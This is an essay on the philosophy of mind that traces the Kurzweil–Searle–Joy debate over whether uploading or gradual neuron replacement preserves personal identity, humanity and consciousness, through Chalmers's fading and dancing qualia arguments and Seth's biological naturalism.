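# Whether Merging with Machines Preserves Humanity, Identity and Consciousness

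## How the question arose: Joy, Kurzweil and Searle, 1998 to 2002

Merging with machines means joining a human mind to machinery that takes over part or all of its thinking. It ranges from an electronic implant that helps a working brain to a computer that runs a copy of a brain that no longer exists, which no one has yet done with a human brain. Advocates expect merger to bring longer lives, faster thought and a way for people to keep up with machines that would otherwise surpass them. Critics doubt that the resulting beings would be the same people, or human, or conscious. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person over time and how a material body comes to have experiences. The argument about merger is newer, and it owes much of its present form to an exchange between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher John Searle and the computer designer Bill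 Joy at the end of the 1990s.

### The conversation and what followed

In the autumn of 1998, the technology writer George Gilder held his Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe. William Dembski moderated a discussion there of Ray Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and recalls the occasion in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2021). Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, gave a talk and then sat on a panel with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness.

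Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and one of the main developers of Berkeley Unix, missed both sessions. He was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar afterwards when Kurzweil came over, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed their argument. Joy (2000) describes the exchange in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people were going to become robots, or fuse with robots, "or something like that". Searle answered that this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious.

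Joy was writing from memory more than a year later, and his wording is imprecise. But as he reports it, Searle's answer does not quite address Kurzweil's claim. Even if no robot can be conscious, people might still turn into robots. They would then stop having experiences, which is a different and more alarming objection.

Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint in the bar, and the book came out in 1999. Searle reviewed it in The New York Review of Books of 8 April that year. According to Searle, Kurzweil foresaw no conflict between people and machines because, within the lifetimes of most people then alive, people would themselves become machines, or more exactly programs ("software, not hardware"). Searle was willing to grant all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power, but replied that none of them bore on consciousness, since a computer simulation of a conscious brain need not itself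 be conscious. He relied on his Chinese Room argument of 1980, which was meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He was also more careful in print than in Joy's recollection of the bar, since he had no objection in principle to a conscious artefact built from something other than neurons and denied only that running the right program would be enough to produce one.

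Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, soon replied to the review. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) called the Chinese Room "hoary" and attributed the disagreement to a gap between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and what newer sciences of mind understood.

Joy's essay appeared in April 2000 and brought the subject to a much larger public. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a news report in the computer trade publication The Register, called the essay a landmark but doubted that a robotic world was possible within its readers' lifetimes, if at all. Joy based his expectation on hardware. He thought that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he judged sufficient for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

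Merger was a side topic in the essay. Joy mainly feared that a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine, unlike a bomb that goes off once, might copy itself and get out of control. He argued for relinquishment, meaning that societies should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the 1972 convention that followed. He thought verification would be difficult but achievable.

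On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec together for a symposium at Stanford. An attendee whose notes appear on the Ceptual Institute's website thought Joy was a sensible, cautious scientist whom the event had cast as the naysayer. The attendee also wrote that Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release.

Discovery Institute Press then published the dispute between Kurzweil and his critics as a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2001), which is also dated June 2002, after its online edition. The Discovery Institute is a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, and several of its fellows were among the critics. Searle's chapter began as his 1999 review. Angelica (2001), a mailing-list message, previewed Kurzweil's reply for the volume, and the sentences Kurzweil quotes from Searle there come from that review. The publisher's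 description opens with the question of whether computers will ever become conscious, then presents what it means to be human as the central question, as if answering one would settle the other.

Kurzweil has continued to make the case. His publisher still asks, on the jacket of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), who people will become if their minds "can be stored and duplicated".

### The forms that merger could take

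Joy described the dream of merger as people gradually replacing themselves with robotic technology and reaching near-immortality by downloading their consciousnesses. This description combines two procedures, gradual replacement and downloading, and surgeons already practise a third, much milder one. The arguments about consciousness and identity lead to different conclusions for each.

The mildest form of merging is the add-on implant, which leaves the brain in place and working. The device supplies or corrects a signal in the nervous system, and the patient's brain learns to use it. In a cochlear implant, a microphone picks up sound, a processor converts it into electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver the pulses to the auditory nerve. Kurzweil cited cochlear implants and implants that relieve Parkinson's disease, and Joy saw such devices as the first signs of something larger. A more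 ambitious implant would add an ability the patient never had, such as extra memory.

Gradual replacement goes further, because machinery replaces living brain tissue. In the scenario as usually told, an engineer picks one small part of the brain, perhaps a single neuron, and works out which signals it sends in response to those it receives. The engineer builds an artificial part that responds in the same way, and a surgeon swaps it in. The neighbouring cells still receive the signals they would have received anyway, so the person notices nothing, or at least reports nothing. The surgeon then replaces the next part, and continues until no biological tissue remains. No one ever switches the person off during this process, and there are never two candidates for being that person.

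Scan-and-copy uploading reads the brain instead of rebuilding it. (Kurzweil and Joy said "downloading"; later writers mostly say "uploading".) Searle's review mocks Kurzweil's version but describes the procedure clearly. A machine scans the entire brain and nervous system, and experts work out from the scan what programs the brain was running. They load those programs, together with the person's stored information, onto an electronic circuit that has more speed, capacity and reliability than neurons. Nanotechnology is then to rebuild the body from small parts, in sturdier materials than flesh. A spare copy of the programs is kept in case of accidents. Most of the trouble arises because the procedure doesn't require the original brain to stop working, so a harmless scan would leave two claimants to the person's name, while a scan that destroyed the brain would leave only one.

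### What Joy asked and what Searle added

Joy asked, if people download themselves into their technology, "what are the chances that we will thereafter be ourselves or even human?" He thought the chances were poor. He wrote that a robotic existence would not be like a human one in any sense that people now understand, that the robots would not be our children, and that humanity might well be lost on this path.

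The line contains two questions. Whether we would be *ourselves* is a question about personal identity, which here means being one and the same individual over time, not self-image or a sense of belonging. Two copies of a newspaper may match in every letter and still be two newspapers, while a woman of seventy is the same person as the girl of seven she once was, though very unlike her. Exact likeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for identity, and a successor with all of someone's memories and habits might or might not be that person. Whether we would be *human* depends on whether the resulting being still belongs to our kind, by its biology or by the sort of life it leads. The same being could meet one of those two standards and fail the other.

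Joy's reply addresses only the second of these, whether we would still be human. After posing the question, he discusses how unlike a human life a robotic one would be, but offers no argument that the original person would be gone. He seems to have thought that losing our humanity would also mean losing ourselves. The word "even" suggests this, since it makes remaining human the lesser demand, something one might hope to keep after losing oneself.

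Searle's objection raises a third question. In the 1999 review, he wrote that anyone seriously considering a move to new hardware should ask whether that hardware will be conscious. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. According to Searle, Kurzweil did not claim to know the answer, but predicted that the machines would say they were conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle thought this was irrelevant, since any programmer can make a computer print that claim.

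Much of the hope for merger depends on functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Similarly, a clock is a clock because it keeps time, whether it runs on springs or quartz. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish to make it stop. If a silicon system can have such a state, it can be in pain, and a mind could in principle move from neurons to chips without loss. Searle rejects functionalism because he thinks experience depends on specific causal powers of the brain, which a program does not gain by describing them accurately.

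### How the three can come apart

Suppose a clinic scans a woman's brain without harming it and builds a conscious duplicate of her, brain and body. The duplicate remembers her childhood and worries about her mortgage. The woman still has whatever illness brought her to the clinic, and if she dies of it next week, the duplicate's good health is not obviously any comfort to her. On the most natural reading, the duplicate is a conscious being, and arguably a human one, but a different person from her. Searle asked which of a thousand such copies would vote, own the house and be married to the spouse. Anyone who thinks that a person simply is the information in a brain will deny that the duplicate is a different person and say that the woman is now in two places.

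In a second, opposite case, a man replaces his body bit by bit over two centuries. He stops ageing and sleeping, acquires senses that no animal has, reads a long book in a few seconds and changes his appearance when he likes (Kurzweil promised these last two). Throughout, he is conscious, remembers the day before and carries on with the projects he had then. It is hard to name a day on which he died and somebody else took over, but about as hard to go on calling him human. Many writers would call him posthuman, meaning a being descended from humans whose make-up or capacities are far outside the present human range. If this description is coherent, Joy's "even" is a mistake, because the man is still himself but no longer human.

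In the third case the successor seems entirely human but has no experiences. It has a human face and a human way of talking, brings up the children, mourns its friends and says it is glad it had the procedure. Its family would notice nothing wrong, and the successor, having no experiences, could not notice either. A patient under deep general anaesthesia is a weaker example of the same separation, because the patient is still human and still the same person although experience has stopped temporarily. It is much less clear whether a person could survive the *permanent* loss of experience, and those who think not will say that identity depends on consciousness, whether or not the reverse is true.

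Functionalists object to the third case for a different reason. They can accept that a puppet might match a human being's outward behaviour without having a mind, say by looking up its replies in an enormous table. But they reject the possibility of a successor whose inner workings do everything a human brain's do and which still feels nothing, because on their theory any system with those workings has the same feelings. Searle thinks such a successor is possible, and that running a program on a computer does not guarantee that the computer feels anything.

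## Searle's objection: a simulated mind need not be a conscious one

Searle's review of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books gives his reasons for doubting that an uploaded person would feel anything. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer program does nothing except manipulate symbols according to formal rules.
2. Manipulating symbols does not by itself produce understanding.
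3. Brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes.
4. So a computer that runs a person's program need not have the brain's power to cause consciousness, and nobody can take it for granted that the computer has experiences.

Searle illustrated the point about symbols with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, scored the positions at the end of each line of play and chose the move that led to the best score. Its programmers chose symbols to represent pieces and moves, but the same symbols could just as well have represented dance steps. Kurzweil had pointed out that some newer machines do not manipulate symbols, because they imitate the brain with neural nets, which are networks of simple processors working in parallel. Searle replied that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry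 out any computation that a neural net can. An uploaded brain would presumably be an enormous simulated network of neurons, so on Searle's argument its likeness to a brain would not make it conscious.

Searle uses the Chinese Room to argue that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He imagines that he is alone in a room with a rule book and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that if he can't come to understand Chinese by following the program, a computer can't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

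However, this example is about understanding, while the worry about uploading is about experience. The man in the room is conscious throughout and lacks only an understanding of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without experience, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

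Searle's argument about consciousness relies more on a comparison with digestion. A perfect computer model of the stomach would represent every step of digestion, yet nobody expects the computer to digest a pizza. Searle calls such a model a simulation and contrasts it with duplication, which means reproducing the causal powers of the original. He says a computer model of a conscious brain is also a simulation. The comparison shows that simulating a process does not generally bring it about, but it leaves open whether consciousness is like digestion in this respect, and Searle's critics think it is not.

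Searle also claims more in places than his premises support. He admits that he cannot prove a computer is not conscious, just as he cannot prove that his chair is not, but he calls the idea "out of the question" on neurobiological grounds. His premises imply only that running a program does not guarantee experience. That is still a serious objection to Kurzweil, who was promising people immortality.

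Searle had one more argument, which he considered fatal to Kurzweil's position. Molecules and mountains exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money or as marriage. Searle says computation is like money, because a computer is a circuit with changing voltages, and it adds two and two only because people have assigned that meaning to the voltages. A headache, by contrast, hurts whether or not anyone thinks the sufferer has one. If Searle is right, running a program cannot be what makes an upload conscious, because whether it is running that program depends on how someone else interprets the circuit.

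Moravec accepted much of this and drew the opposite conclusion. A machine that can attribute beliefs and feelings to others, he wrote, can also attribute them to itself, and then it no longer needs an outside observer. He even allowed that, under some very complicated interpretation, the moving particles of a rock would contain minds. But his reply looks circular, since the machine must already be making attributions in its own right before it can make one about itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers functionalists a better answer. It agrees that an observer cannot make a lookup table conscious by mapping its entries onto a mind. On this account, consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, which an experimenter could reveal by intervening on some of its parts and seeing how the others respond.

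### The letters of May 1999

Kurzweil's answer appeared in The New York Review of Books on 20 May 1999, with a rejoinder from Searle. Kurzweil answered the Chinese Room with what philosophers call the systems reply. He argued that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, a small part of a larger system, and that the understanding is spread across the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do. Moravec's letter made the same point. He estimated that a human clerk would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation, and argued that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on all that paper.

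Searle answered that the amount of paper does not matter. The man does not understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and the whole system has no way to do so either.

Searle's reply answers the complaint that he had considered only one component of the system, but it doesn't explain how a brain gets from electrical and chemical signals to meaning when no single neuron has access to meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1984 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly doubt that their joint activity produced someone who understood English. Searle could say that neurons have causal powers that symbols lack, but then his case would depend on that claim about brains, and the room would add little to it.

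*Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) records a debate at MIT in which a later opponent of Kurzweil's, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, applied the argument directly to consciousness. He began with the portability of software. Anyone can take a program off one machine and run it on another, or work through its instructions by hand. Gelernter could imagine executing any program by hand without creating a new "node of consciousness". He said a brain has no portable layer like software. If he is right, the portability that makes uploading attractive is also the reason to doubt that an upload would feel anything.

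Kurzweil replied that Gelernter was thinking of the software of 2006. He argued that a brain has 100 trillion connections, all working at once, and that consciousness emerges from a system of that complexity. Both men relied mostly on intuition. Gelernter could not see how experience would arise from executing instructions, but nobody can see how it arises from neurons either. The philosopher Leibniz made this point about machines three centuries ago, when he imagined walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only its parts interacting, and would not see how they produce experience.

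In reply to the digestion comparison, Kurzweil agreed that a computer model of a stomach will not digest a pizza, but said that a properly designed artificial stomach would. For the brain, he had in mind a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of its causal powers, which would be neither a simulation nor a replica in the same material. He added that doctors already had such replacements for parts of the brain, to overcome deafness and Parkinson's disease.

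Searle thought the phrase "functionally equivalent" hid the problem because it could mean two things. A device might make a system behave as if it were conscious, or it might cause conscious states, and Kurzweil had not said which he meant. A pocket calculator is at least as good as Searle at producing answers to sums, but it isn't equivalent to him at producing the conscious thoughts that accompany doing them.

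If anything, the artificial stomach supports Searle. Everyone agrees on what a stomach is for, and an engineer can check whether the food has broken down. An artificial brain that sends the right signals to the muscles does part of a brain's work, but Searle and Kurzweil disagree about whether it also produces consciousness. The medical devices do not help Kurzweil's case much either. A cochlear implant leaves the hearing itself to the patient's living brain, so its success does not show whether a device could take over the part of the brain where the experience of sound arises. Searle had never denied that implants work. His review describes the treatment of Parkinson's disease by implant as a real causal effect on the brain.

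### Whether Kurzweil gave up his claim about software

Searle also objected to Kurzweil's argument about brain implants. Kurzweil had asked in his book why, if implants can already duplicate some functions of the brain, surgeons could not gradually replace all of it and preserve the patient's consciousness. Searle answered that Kurzweil was "abandoning the main thesis of the book", which was that consciousness is entirely a matter of computation. Anyone who hopes to preserve consciousness by installing parts with the right causal powers is relying on hardware, whereas Kurzweil had said that people would be software.

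A functionalist would say that Searle has misread the purpose of the example. If each artificial part has nothing in common with the neuron it replaces except how it responds to signals, and the patient's experience still continues, then the experience never depended on what the neurons were made of. Whether it would continue is a separate dispute, but gradual replacement is at least an argument for functionalism, and Kurzweil did not contradict himself by using it.

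Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes less than Kurzweil needed. After gradual replacement, a patient's head contains small devices that act on one another much as the neurons did. Scan-and-copy uploading instead produces a general-purpose computer that calculates what such devices would do. Someone could reasonably believe that the first is conscious and doubt that the second is, and Searle's own position allows this. Most of what Kurzweil promised depends on the second being conscious. He wrote in the book that "Our immortality will be a matter of being sufficiently careful to make frequent backups", and only a program can be stored as a backup. Searle's charge of inconsistency is therefore unfair, but he was right that working implants do nothing to support the promise of immortality as software.

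*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* suggests how a functionalist might close this gap. If an artificial system has the same internal causal organisation as a conscious brain, in the respects that matter, its different material is no reason to deny that it is conscious. The defender of uploading would then have to show that an ordinary computer really has this organisation, rather than just containing a description of it. The paper also warns that a device which reproduces only outward behaviour may lack the internal mechanism on which consciousness depends. In gradual replacement, too, a single large prosthesis could send all the right signals to the surrounding tissue and still lack the internal processes of the region it replaced. Replacing neurons one at a time would preserve far more of that inner organisation.

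### What each man conceded

In his review, Searle had allowed that an artificial brain might be conscious. He compared building one to building an artificial heart, which requires finding out how the organ works and then making something with an equally effective mechanism. But he thought that neuroscientists had very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, and that until they found out, engineers were very unlikely to reproduce it in other materials. In his letter, Kurzweil nonetheless accused him of holding that nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters "or some other specific biological process". Searle corrected him on the same page, but Kurzweil made the same joke at MIT seven years later.

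Kurzweil also made a concession, the more troubling of the two for anyone considering uploading. In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that nobody can propose an objective consciousness detector without building philosophical assumptions into it. He called his forecast that people would come to believe the machines "a political and psychological prediction", not one that scientists could verify. At MIT he said that consciousness does not depend on the substrate, the material a system is made of, but immediately added that this was not a scientific view either.

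With these concessions, the two men were closer than the tone of their letters suggests. Both thought an artificial brain might be conscious, and neither had a test for it. They still disagreed about whether running the right program is enough for consciousness. An upload's testimony would not help settle this, because an accurate copy of a person's brain would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

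### Biological naturalism since 2025

In April 2025 Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, published a new case for a position close to Searle's in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025). Searle used "biological naturalism" for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of processes in the brain. Seth borrows the term for the claim that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, can be conscious. In *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critic who had thought this view poorly motivated called Seth's article probably its most developed defence.

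Seth also argues separately against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that the claim that computation is not sufficient for consciousness is independent of the claim that life is necessary for it. The first claim, if true, is very probably enough to rule out consciousness in digital machines, including a human upload on a digital computer, even if the second is never proved.

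Seth's main argument against sufficiency is that a brain does not divide into software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on any machine, but brains evolved under no pressure to work that way. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical messengers, diffuses freely through cell membranes, so an artificial substitute for brain tissue would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some nerve impulses seem to help maintain the cell as well as carry signals, by protecting it from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Exact timing also matters in a brain, whereas a digital computation depends only on the order of its steps.

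He also argues that brains use too little energy for the constant error correction needed to keep software independent of its hardware. If they compute at all, they probably perform what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which is inseparable from the particular machine that carries it out. On this account, a person's head may contain no program that could be scanned or backed up.

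A defender of uploading can answer that a sufficiently detailed simulation would include all of this. According to the introduction to Seth's interview in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a complete simulation of a brain would also have to simulate its metabolism. That makes the engineering harder, since a scan of the wiring alone would miss most of what is needed. Seth also gives the same reply as Searle. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer", he writes, and in the same way a simulated metabolism does not keep anything alive.

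One participant in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* objects that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. This is true, but Seth already accepts that simulating a computation reproduces it. The example therefore doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like addition, which a simulation can perform, or more like rain, which it can't produce. Another comment there is that thinking seems computational and consciousness seems similar to thinking, but that no really compelling version of this argument has turned up.

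Seth's positive case, that consciousness depends on life, is more speculative. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its guesses when they fail. Some of these guesses are about the body's own condition and serve to keep it within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are closely connected to this regulation, and that the same drive to stay alive extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own material. He connects these levels through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms resist falling into disorder. An upload on a server has no living body to regulate and does not maintain its own circuits, so on this view it lacks the processes that gave rise to experience. Seth allows that living systems not made of carbon might be conscious.

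Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks its reliance on predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build the relevant properties into parts that are not alive, which would be good news for a person with an artificial brain. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. A person partway through gradual replacement would be such a hybrid. But the existence of hybrids does not show which of them have experiences, so the argument supports uncertainty more than confidence in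 merger.

Biological naturalism has gained ground lately, partly because of AI. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) notes that systems which pass for human in conversation without being conscious have cast doubt on computational functionalism. This evidence is weaker against uploading, because a chatbot produces sentences very differently from a brain, while an upload would reproduce the brain's organisation, at least in simulation. A functionalist can therefore deny that a chatbot is conscious and still think an upload might be.

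Seth's view has different consequences for each form of merger. An add-on implant leaves a living brain in place, so he has no reason to expect a loss of experience. A scan-and-copy upload on a digital computer would probably feel nothing. Whether gradual replacement preserves consciousness depends on the parts. If consciousness requires precise timing or electrical fields, hardware that works more like nerve tissue might supply them. If it requires something like metabolism, the replacement parts would themselves have to be alive in some sense. They might well age and die too, which would remove much of the reason for the operation. Ned Block's "meat hypothesis", which *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes, similarly proposes that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations as well as on the computations.

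### What indicators could reveal about an upload

Other researchers set aside the dispute over materials and look for features that matter according to theories of consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took this approach in an influential 2023 review of AI systems, which Seth discusses. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain shares it widely among its systems. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when another mental state represents it as such. Attention schema theory traces consciousness to a model of the control of attention. Researchers can check a machine's architecture for these features and treat them as indicators of consciousness.

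Butlin, Long and colleagues considered only theories and models that assume computational functionalism, and they acknowledged that their conclusions depend on it. Their indicators can still distinguish better candidates for consciousness from worse ones among AI systems designed from scratch. They are much less informative about an upload, because an accurate emulation of a human brain would have all the functional features of the original, including a global workspace if the original had one, and so would pass almost automatically. Searle and Seth would reply that this result depends on computational functionalism, which they reject.

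The indicators would be more useful for people who had altered their minds after merging. A memory implant that supplied facts to the brain's workspace would leave the indicators unchanged. If engineers removed the workspace from an upload so that it could read a book in a few seconds, the upload would fail one of them. By functionalists' own standards, it would then be a weaker candidate for consciousness than the person who was scanned.

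## Whether consciousness would survive neuron-by-neuron replacement

Kurzweil was borrowing a case familiar to philosophers when he asked why surgeons could not replace a whole brain bit by bit and keep the patient conscious. Zenon Pylyshyn had used it against Searle in 1980, and Searle called it "something of an old chestnut" in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The case is appealing because the patient stays awake. If neurons contribute something to experience that chips can't, the patient should feel the loss as it happens and be able to tell the surgeon. Most of the dispute is about whether the patient could report the loss, or even notice it.

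### Moravec's surgeon and Searle's chips

The most detailed version comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a fully conscious patient in an operating room. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain's surface, maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres and records the pulses passing among the neurons there. It then writes a program that models this layer and starts it on a computer beside the table. The program receives the same inputs as the living cells, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match theirs almost perfectly.

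The patient also gets a button that, while held down, makes electrodes override the tissue and send the program's outputs to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button a few times and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, sucks away the redundant cells and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The abandoned body dies, and the patient opens the eyes of an artificial body.

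The surgeon has already matched the program's outputs to those of the tissue, so the button Moravec offers as reassurance doesn't change the signals reaching the rest of the brain, including whatever part judges that there is "no difference". Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, thought the volunteer might fail to notice a real loss. Many parts of the cortex do such subtle work, he argued, that a volunteer could easily miss one of them stopping. As the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the volunteer's mind would remain to notice anything, and awareness would disappear.

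Searle imagined a patient who is going blind because the brain is deteriorating. Doctors insert silicon chips into the visual cortex and restore the patient's sight. As the brain continues to deteriorate, they implant more chips, until the skull contains only silicon. Searle thought that this story could end in three ways and that logic alone could not rule out any of them.

Searle describes three possible outcomes for a patient whose neurons are replaced with chips. In the first, the chips have the same power to cause experience as the neurons, so the patient's mental life continues exactly as before. Searle considers this conceivable but "empirically absurd". In the second, experience shrinks while behaviour stays normal. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly report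 a red object. Observers think the operation is a success, while "from the inside you are gradually dying". In the third, the patient's mental life survives but the behaviour disappears, so the patient lies paralysed and fully conscious while the doctors discuss unplugging the system. Searle points out that something similar happens in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse people while they remain fully aware.

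Searle wanted to show that consciousness and behaviour are independent, so he only needed the three endings to be conceivable. Anyone considering the operation, however, would want to know which one would happen.

### Fading qualia

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers tries to answer this question in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level of detail, has exactly similar experiences.

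Chalmers uses "functional organisation" to mean a pattern of causal interaction among a system's components. A description of it lists the components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the present states of the others and on outside inputs. What the components are made of does not matter. Chalmers thinks a neuron-level description of the brain is probably detailed enough. Sharing a functional organisation is a much stricter requirement than behaving alike, which even a lookup table might meet.

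His first argument supposes that the principle is false and tries to show that this leads somewhere unbelievable:

1. Suppose that a silicon system has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but feels nothing.
2. Then a surgeon could in principle turn the person into such a system one neuron at a time, keeping the organisation the same at every step.
3. Along the way, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
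4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because the loss of a single neuron would then wipe out a whole field of experience.
5. If it fades gradually, someone partway through is conscious and rational but completely wrong about what he or she is experiencing.
6. It is very unlikely that such a person is possible.
7. So the silicon system probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with a fan at a basketball game, who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. Joe is the same fan with perhaps half his neurons replaced with chips. By hypothesis, Joe sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest of twinges. But his neurons and chips together do exactly what the original neurons did, so he exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He isn't lying, and on any account that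 ties judgement to what the brain does, he believes what he says. Concentrating harder wouldn't help him, because his powers of concentration are part of the organisation that the replacement left unchanged.

Chalmers finds this hard to accept because, in every case people know of, experience and judgement change together. Someone falling asleep has dimmer experiences but does not still think they are vivid. Some patients with brain damage are blind and insist they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone at the game. Chalmers admits that Joe is logically possible. He claims only that a world in which rational people could be so mistaken about themselves is much less likely than one in which the chips preserve experience.

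Searle's trapped patient seems to avoid the problem, since that patient knows that consciousness is fading and merely can't say so. Chalmers replies that the system has no room for this knowledge, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in someone with an intact brain at a basketball game. Nothing in the brain could then amount to horror or amazement, unless the mind doesn't depend on the brain at all.

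Chalmers's argument applies to neuron-by-neuron replacement, but Searle described a looser kind of replacement. In his scenario, the regions responsible for consciousness decay while chips reproduce the inputs and outputs of the nervous system as a whole. The patient's inner organisation changes, so Chalmers's principle does not apply, and a crude prosthesis might leave someone trapped in the way Searle feared.

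### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that a silicon brain would feel something. The patient might come round from the operation seeing blue wherever he or she used to see red, and calling it "red". Patients partway through might see shades of purple, but they would not be badly wrong about anything, because they would still see differences where they said there were differences. Chalmers therefore needs another argument:

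1. Suppose that two systems have the same functional organisation but different experiences, so that one sees red where the other sees blue.
2. In a series of small replacements leading from one to the other, some two systems must differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and yet have noticeably different experiences, since nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable jumps.
3. A surgeon could take the silicon circuit that makes the difference and install it in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch that chooses between the neurons and the chips.
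4. Flipping the switch would then change the person's experience from red to blue, and flipping it back would restore the red.
5. The person would not notice, because the functional organisation stays the same throughout.
6. It is extremely unlikely that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change.
7. So the two systems probably have the same experiences.

The switch works like Moravec's pushbutton but serves a different purpose. It gives one person both experiences, a moment apart, while they look straight at an apple. Joe's colours, by contrast, may have faded over a long series of operations, and he never compares the faded red with the original. With the switch, the colours "dance" before the person's eyes, yet the person carries on as if nothing had happened. In 1995 Chalmers thought this made the switch argument stronger than the one about Joe, and he also used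 it against the possibility of a silicon brain with no experience at all.

Chalmers once ranked the switching argument above the fading argument, but he now thinks the fading argument is stronger, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025). One weakness of the switching argument is that people notice a change by comparing the present with a memory of a moment ago, and flipping the switch doesn't alter how the brain makes that comparison. Chalmers also concedes that the argument doesn't rule out very slight changes of shade or changes at the unattended edge of the visual field, and that it doesn't quite cover changes of speed, because a surgeon can't wire a circuit that runs much faster than a brain into a living one. The gap about speed applies to Moravec's patients, who turn their speed up a thousandfold as soon as they leave the operating room. Chalmers answers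 that the surgeon could test a slowed-down version of the fast system, and that it would be odd if speed alone could change the colour an apple appears to have.

Chalmers has another reason for thinking that the material neurons are made of can't matter. The molecules in everyone's neurons change from moment to moment while the neurons go on doing the same work. If experience depended on such details, the colours people experience might be changing right now without anybody noticing. Chalmers sees no principled place to draw a line between what matters to experience and what doesn't, except at functional organisation. A biological naturalist such as Seth could draw it at life instead, since constantly renewing molecules is part of staying alive.

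### Whether the patient would notice

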